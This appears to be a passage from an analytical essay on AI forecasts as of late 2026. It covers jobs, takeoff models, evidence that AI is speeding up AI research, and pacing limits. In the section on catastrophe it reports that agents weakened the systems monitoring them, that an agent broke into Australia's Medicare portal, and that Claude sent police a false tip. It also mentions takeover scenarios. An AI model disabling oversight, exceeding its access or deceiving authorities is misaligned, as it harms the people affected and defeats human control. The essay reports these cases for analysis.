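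### Jobs and the economy

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they could within five years. In 2025 radiologists were still in short supply and used AI as an aid. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026), an article on a conservative news site, reports that Hinton has since admitted his mistake and uses the case to argue against "AI doomerism" in general. One mistake about one profession is too little evidence for that broader argument. It does show that predicting what will happen to a job takes more than predicting whether AI can do its main task, since radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the result.

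In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period runs until May 2030, so the forecast has neither failed nor succeeded. In November 2026 unemployment was 4.0%, although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

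Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). The US labour force is roughly 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 4% to 10% would mean about ten million more people out of work, nearly 50 times the number of layoffs Goldman counted. The bank also estimates that work related to data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs above trend.

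Companies may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, which would make the count of layoffs attributed to AI too high. But the count also leaves out people companies never hired, who matter most for a forecast about entry-level jobs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expects beginners' share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies to stay near its current low, and some of the experts cite AI as a reason. The national unemployment rate could be low even while graduates struggle to find work.

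Most people on the institute's panel, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Two studies of programmers help explain how AI can improve so quickly with so little effect on the economy. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of changes proposed per developer doubled, and the share later withdrawn did not rise. But a change is easy to split into smaller ones, and the target gave developers a reason to do so.

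Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programming activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

A speed-up of one step can produce this result without any fault in the code. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work of releasing a program, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. The other 64%, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing, takes as long as before. The time per release becomes

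0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, which allows about 30% more releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the gain would be only about 56%. To go further, AI has to speed up the other steps too. Review seems to be the tightest of them, since an Ars Technica report that AI Forecast Ledger cites describes it as a bottleneck that absorbs the gains. And at the end of the process, people still have only so much time to try new software.

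### Who was too early and who was too late?

The pattern that Patel suggested is partly a difference between forecasters. The table sorts the recent record by who made the forecast.

| Forecasters | What AI could do | Use and consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Much too slow | Revenue too low |
| AI experts and researchers | Too slow | Little effect on GDP or jobs by now, correctly |
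| The 421 people in the 2025 survey | About right | Revenue too low, public concern too high |
| Authors of *AI 2027* | Somewhat too fast | Revenue right or too low, public concern and China's response too fast |
| Heads of AI companies | Slightly too fast | AI-written code too fast |

AI has improved on benchmarks sooner than superforecasters predicted and affected jobs later than chief executives predicted. That difference could come from who made the forecasts as well as from what they were forecasting. Chief executives also get on lists of failed predictions because they make bold claims in public.

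A better test is one forecaster's record on both AI capabilities and their social effects. In 2021, Kokotajlo published a set of forecasts called "What 2026 Looks Like". He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and it did so in late 2022. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he expected had not happened when Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reviewed the forecasts in 2025. These results fit the pattern of capabilities arriving earlier than forecast and social effects arriving later. One of his policy forecasts doesn't fit, because the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in late 2022, well before the mid-2024 date he had given.

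The consequences that came early, such as revenue and export controls, needed decisions by relatively few people. A company can buy access to a model in an afternoon, but reorganising a hospital or persuading voters that AI is the country's biggest problem takes much longer. In the 2025 survey, the median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Forecasts of consequences therefore don't all err in the same way, and forecasts of disruption probably go wrong most often when they leave out the slower institutional and political changes.

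Some of the boldest forecasts by AI companies are still unresolved. Anthropic has predicted something like AGI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that events will clearly refute this by mid-2027, but also notes that it is unclear what probability Anthropic meant. Some of Anthropic's statements sounded like more than 50%. A company that leaves the probability vague can claim credit if AGI arrives on time and otherwise say it only meant that AGI was possible.

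### Catastrophe

None of the 23 missed deadlines on Keenable's list or the five settled forecasts in the AI Forecast Ledger was about a catastrophe. Most people who warn of catastrophe give no date, or a date that has not yet passed. The table lists some dated claims about danger, including three about warning signs.

| Claim | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI raises its rating of its models' hacking risk to "medium" (survey median 60%) | End of 2025 | Yes |
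| OpenAI raises its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high" (30%) | End of 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating for model autonomy to "medium" (65%) | End of 2025 | Yes |
| An AI able to overthrow the government exists (Christiano, 1 in 3 if development isn't slowed) | Late 2027 | Open |
| AI has wiped out humanity (a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky) | 1 January 2030 | Open |
| AI takes control (one ending of *AI 2027*) | 2030 | Open |

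The 421 forecasters' answers on OpenAI's ratings had a Brier score of 0.26, about what they would have got by answering 50% each time. They did worst on biological and chemical weapons, where they doubted AI would soon give useful help to people without expertise. But OpenAI rates its own models, so these three questions were partly about what the company would choose to announce, and none of them was about actual harm.

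Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, made his bet with Bryan Caplan in 2017. Caplan paid him $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here in 2030. The bet is weak evidence of how likely Yudkowsky thought extinction was. Money invested at 5% a year above inflation would almost double in 13 years, so someone who could earn that return would gain from the bet, on average, even if they thought extinction was only about 6% likely.

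People who say that forecasts of AI catastrophe have always been wrong are relying on a very short record. For the same reason, people who make such forecasts can't point to past successes.

Smaller incidents have happened. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). That year an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. Anthropic reported that Claude had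 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and submitted 20 visa forms on a US government website.

These cases show that companies don't fully control their agents, which counts against anyone who claimed otherwise. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because someone who puts the risk at 30% and someone who puts it at 1% could both have expected a few dozen embarrassing failures once millions of people were using agents. The number of published cases also depends on how much the companies choose to disclose.

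Software flaws give a larger sample. Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that by mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400. But many of the new entries are old flaws that defenders have found and can now repair. A forecast of a surge in AI-discovered flaws for 2026 would have been right, but not a forecast that the internet would break down.

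The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between the accuracy of participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of long-term risks, though many of those questions were not about AI. Superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks is a reason to distrust their dates for AGI, but it doesn't show that their low estimates of extinction risk are wrong. The tournament's next set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

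## What do failed collapse predictions imply for the timing of an AI takeoff?

Some lessons from failed collapse predictions apply to an AI takeoff, but others have the opposite implication, because rulers, soldiers and creditors work to prevent a collapse, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up the growth that a takeoff consists of.

### Where the comparison holds

An AI takeoff also has buffers that delay it, which are shortages of chips, good ideas and time to run experiments. The richest people in a dictatorship defend the buffers that delay its collapse, but the richest people in AI are trying to remove the ones that delay a takeoff. Analysts who thought food shortages would bring down North Korea overlooked its government's determination to find other supplies, and analysts who think a chip shortage will hold AI back may be overlooking companies' determination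 to find more chips. The mistake in both cases is to treat as fixed something that powerful people are trying to change, which makes a collapse look too near and a takeoff too far away.

Both a collapse and an AI takeoff can happen quickly after a long delay. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's models hardly improved at predicting text between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved a great deal within months. Anyone who took those years as proof of a permanent limit made the same mistake as the diplomats who decided in 2023 that Assad was safe.

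The idea of hidden thresholds applies only partly to AI takeoff. In Kuran's account, revolutions surprise people because citizens hide their views. In AI research, the uncertainty is about which task will be the last to need a person. Suppose a project has ten steps of one week each, and AI learns to do nine of them instantly. The project still takes a week, because a person has to do the tenth. Once AI can do that step too, the delay disappears, and good measurements of the other nine steps would have given little warning of the speedup.

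An AI takeoff would probably be slower than the fastest political collapses. Assad's army dissolved in eleven days because each soldier could decide in a moment to go home. A company has to train a new model, and *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. Even a very fast takeoff would therefore probably last months, unless AI found large improvements that needed no new training run.

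The biggest disadvantage of forecasting an AI takeoff, compared with a regime's collapse, is the lack of a base rate. Geddes and colleagues could study 280 autocratic regimes, but nobody has observed an AI takeoff. The two closest precedents, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, were much slower. Forecasters have to rely on theory or on a growth curve instead.

### Fast software and slow institutions

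The theory behind a fast takeoff is that software can improve without new factories. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a company can run thousands of copies on chips it already owns. The copies find better algorithms, which make them more capable, so they find the next improvements sooner.

This loop speeds up only if new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays the same, and software becomes twice as good in the first year. The table shows how many months each further doubling takes. The "return" is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

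| Return on research | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 35 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 63 |

When AI does all the work, progress accelerates if the return is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), thought such a loop had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. They based these judgements on rough estimates of past returns. The main objection is that researchers need to run experiments, and thousands of AI researchers would have to share the same chips.

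In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades. They argue that inventing a method, building it into products and getting people to adopt those products each have their own speed limit. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners rebuilt them around the new machines. AI also has to learn many jobs by practising them in the real world, where mistakes have serious consequences and learning is slow.

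Both views could be right, because AI could speed up its own development within a few companies while hospitals and courts change slowly. They are harder to reconcile on catastrophe, because a model that can break into computer systems could do great damage before any hospital has adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that capability is not the same as power, since an AI also needs access to money, machines and people, which institutions can refuse. That is true, but safety then depends on institutions refusing that access, and the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal got in without permission.

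### The population that was due to become infinite

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They took 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve to them. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. The article assumed the reverse for humans, because people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population finds better ways to feed itself and grows faster. This led to the equation

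N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population doubles roughly every time the remaining wait halves. In 1960 about 67 years were left, so the next doubling should take about 33 years, the one after that about 17, then 8 and so on. However many of these waits we add up, the total never exceeds 67 years. The population would thus pass every limit before the end of 2026. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. An ordinary exponential curve, which always takes equally long to double, has none.

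| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For about three decades the forecast looked good, and if anything too cautious. In 1994, halfway to the predicted date, the population was still ahead of the equation's schedule, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

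By then its central assumption had already failed. The population's yearly growth rate had peaked at 2.1% in 1968, but the equation required it to keep rising, to about 2.7% by 1990, when the true rate was below 2%. Someone checking the growth rate could have rejected the equation long before someone checking only the total, because the population had run ahead of the curve and took years to fall behind it.

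Growth slowed because people changed their behaviour. *The World Population Singularity* explains that better harvests improved health, education and incomes. Many fewer children died as a result, and parents who expected their children to survive had fewer of them. More people still produced more food, but the loop broke because the extra food no longer led to more people.

Von Foerster did not take the date literally. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the exact day was a joke. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that von Foerster expected some limit to stop population growth.

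The serious version of the date was 2026.87, plus or minus five and a half years. Read literally, that range runs into 2032, so doomsday is not yet overdue. But the range assumes the equation is right, so it leaves out the main risk, which was that the equation is wrong. The curve didn't fix the date firmly either. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a similar curve with a steeper exponent and a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well, judging by eye.

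### Roodman's model and what an infinity can mean

Sixty years later David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a related curve to the value of everything the world produces. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) uses estimates from 10,000 BCE, when output was about $1.6 billion a year, to 2019, when it was about $74 trillion. The model includes random shocks, which represent events such as wars and plagues, so each run gives a different history. Output still becomes infinite in nearly every run. In runs starting from 2019, the median date when this happens is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

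Roodman shows how this happens with an invented economy. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit a year. If labour, capital and skills all double within a generation, output doubles. If technology doubles too, output quadruples. The economy then has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation each input grows by four units instead of one, from two to six. Inputs have tripled, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Growth accelerates because richer societies invest more in technology, and everyone can use the same idea at once.

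Many economic models avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a steady rate whatever the economy does. The economist Robert Solow joked that it is one thing to say a quantity will eventually pass any limit, and another to say it will do so "before Christmas". The same distinction applies to people who believe in an eventual collapse and then set a date for it.

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the model must break down at some point before the singularity. Roodman considers several ways this could happen. New ideas take time to spread, which would keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. Growth could use up natural resources, and when he added them to a version of the model, the boom turned into a crash. Or people could change their behavior, as parents did in the 1960s. The infinity therefore suggests that steady growth may not last, but we can't tell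 from it what will happen instead.

The predicted date is much less trustworthy than the predicted instability. Roodman's range of dates, like von Foerster's, assumes that the model has the right form, and his own tests cast doubt on that. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile of its forecasts. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicted.

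*1960* (Alexander, 2019) connects this history to AI. The old loop ran from wealth to people to ideas and back to wealth, and it weakened when wealth stopped producing more people. AI could repair it by turning money directly into researchers. This is a good reason to take an AI takeoff seriously, but it doesn't make 2047 a better forecast. The date would depend on when AI becomes able to do research, and we can't infer that from ancient economic data.

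### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

By late 2026 researchers could look for the start of such a loop directly. The most detailed outside study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and had unusual access to the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's research work probably caused most of the speed-up, and saw no clear bottleneck ahead. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

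Another possible explanation for Anthropic's faster progress involves no feedback loop. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of blog posts, notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, once, in 2024. That was when OpenAI began training models to reason at length before answering, and AI agents were too weak then to have caused the speedup. Anthropic may simply have made the same change a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates the industry's acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, though it finds no acceleration on one of its four measures. In 2027, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new speed if reasoning is the cause, but should keep getting faster if AI's contribution to research is the cause.

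Anthropic has also estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and other reports. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that every leading company publish this figure. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) adds that Claude did none of the measured work fully on its own, and that Claude itself rated the tasks. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the company would work only about 35% faster. Doubling its speed would therefore require large gains in the work that people still lead, or some other change, such as more chips.

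Someone could easily repeat von Foerster's mistake with the 26% figure, too. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 51% in February 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, which often describes how a technology spreads, reaches 92%. Two observations aren't enough to determine which curve is right, or whether either is.

Models look less impressive in tests of whole research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which leading models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. The test covers only one invention, and a model could be poor at inventing and still save researchers a lot of work. But it measures results, whereas Anthropic's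 figure depends on a model's assessment of its own contribution.

Google DeepMind has given two accounts of AI's role in its research that are hard to reconcile. In October, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some parts. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the quality and release speed of the Gemini 4 models (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). AI could have improved the models a lot without speeding up R&D as a whole, and its role may have changed in the six weeks between the two accounts. Still, the October finding deserves more weight than a remark to a newspaper because it came from a formal safety assessment with a stated question.

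A model first learns to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it does so. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means the probability that a new model typically gives to the correct next piece of text grew by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

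The writer gw thinks ordinary human work may explain the bend in the curve. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so a backlog of ideas and unused chips could have produced gains all at once. If so, the curve should flatten when the backlog runs out. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the bend may be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Broader measures of capability show no matching bend. METR suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer answers, but called this a hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

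The evidence favours some acceleration at the leading companies in 2026. There is much weaker evidence that AI caused the acceleration or that the acceleration will be self-reinforcing.

### How to state a timing claim

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027. Without a probability, a 2027 with no such burst wouldn't prove that forecast wrong. A forecast that people can score and use needs a probability for each year, separate estimates for each step from capability to harm, and a list of signs that would change it.

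The following numbers are invented. Suppose a forecaster considers an AI that can run a research laboratory without human help. They think it has a 30% chance of arriving in 2027 and, if it hasn't arrived by then, a 50% chance of arriving in 2028. The chance that it arrives by the end of 2028 is

1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%

They also think that, once it exists, there is a 20% chance of severe disruption within a year, which they define as US unemployment above 10% or a week-long failure of a national payment or power system. The chance that both things happen is

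0.65 × 0.20 = 13%

| When the capability arrives | Chance | Chance that severe disruption follows within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 6% |
| 2028 | 35% | 7% |
| Later or never | 35% | Outside this forecast |
| Total by the end of 2028 | 65% | 13% |

The forecaster thinks a disaster is unlikely, though a reader who heard only "65% by 2028" might think they expected one. The 13% excludes disruption from weaker AI and disruption that comes more than a year after the capability arrives.

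The forecast now has to change with events. If 2027 passes without the capability, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2028 falls to 50%, and the overall chance of disruption falls to 10%. Had Gordon Chang forecast this way, he would have had to lower his odds as his deadline approached. If the capability arrives in June 2027, the chance of disruption within the following year becomes 20%.

The disputes about the 2026 evidence suggest signs to name in advance.

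| Sign by the end of 2027 | What it would change |
|---|---|
| AI matches most of the human improvement in several tests of new research ideas | Raises the chance of the capability |
| OpenAI's loss returns to falling by about 0.02 a year | Lowers it, and supports the backlog explanation |
| Anthropic's pace doubles again, with outside access to the evidence | Raises it, and counts against the one-off explanation |
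| Companies let AI act in payment and power systems without human approval | Raises the chance that disruption follows |

Dividing the path to an event into many steps can make the event look misleadingly unlikely. Ten steps with a 70% chance each yield a total of under 3%. But each step's probability has to assume that all the earlier steps have happened, which often raises it a great deal. For example, an AI that has already automated research is more likely than today's models to be able to break into other computer systems.

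### Acting without a date

People who warn about AI worry that a false alarm will make the public ignore the next warning. Researchers have studied this effect mostly in tornado warnings, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. They estimated 12% to 29% more deaths where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, after controlling for other differences. This suggests that false alarms can lead to more deaths, though they did not observe whether people took shelter.

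*Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), by JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, found no such effect in surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states. The actual false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they said they would protect themselves, and people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. But what people say in a survey may differ from what they do during a warning, so the two results can both be true.

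In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made little difference, but adding the probability of frost led people to follow the advice more often and make better decisions. This favours giving a probability of AI catastrophe, such as 13%, over calling it "imminent". The comparison with AI is loose, since people get many weather warnings from one official source and can see afterwards whether the warnings were right.

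Preparing too early wastes money, delays useful products and may exhaust the public's patience, but preparing too late may be impossible to correct. Which mistake is worse depends on the precaution, as another invented example shows. Suppose severe disruption would cost 100. A team of outside inspectors would cost 1, take 18 months to set up and reduce the damage by a quarter. A temporary halt to training would cost 8, could start at once and would reduce the damage by half.

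| Measure | Cost | Expected saving now, at 13% | Expected saving once the capability exists, at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 1 | 3.25 | 0, because they would arrive too late |
| Temporary halt | 8 | 6.5 | 10 |

The government should hire the inspectors now, even though disruption probably won't come. It should hold off on the halt until the capability appears, but prepare beforehand so that it can act quickly. It can make both decisions without knowing what year a takeoff would begin.

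Some 2026 proposals follow this logic by tying a slowdown to what AI can do instead of to a date. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for using pretraining loss as a shared measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains how this would work. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Dario Amodei has also called for coordination on pacing, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures such as the share of its research that AI leads.

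A limit on loss avoids the need to forecast a date, but it works only as well as loss measures capability. Lorica notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Pretraining loss doesn't capture this stage. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Companies could also find better training methods while they waited, then advance suddenly when the limit rose. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but published Anthropic's loss figures along with the criticism.

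Using several measures would make a limit harder to evade, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A limit therefore has to be set well below the level people fear. If a training run takes four months and outside testing another two, a company that stops only when the results come in has had half a year to go past the limit.
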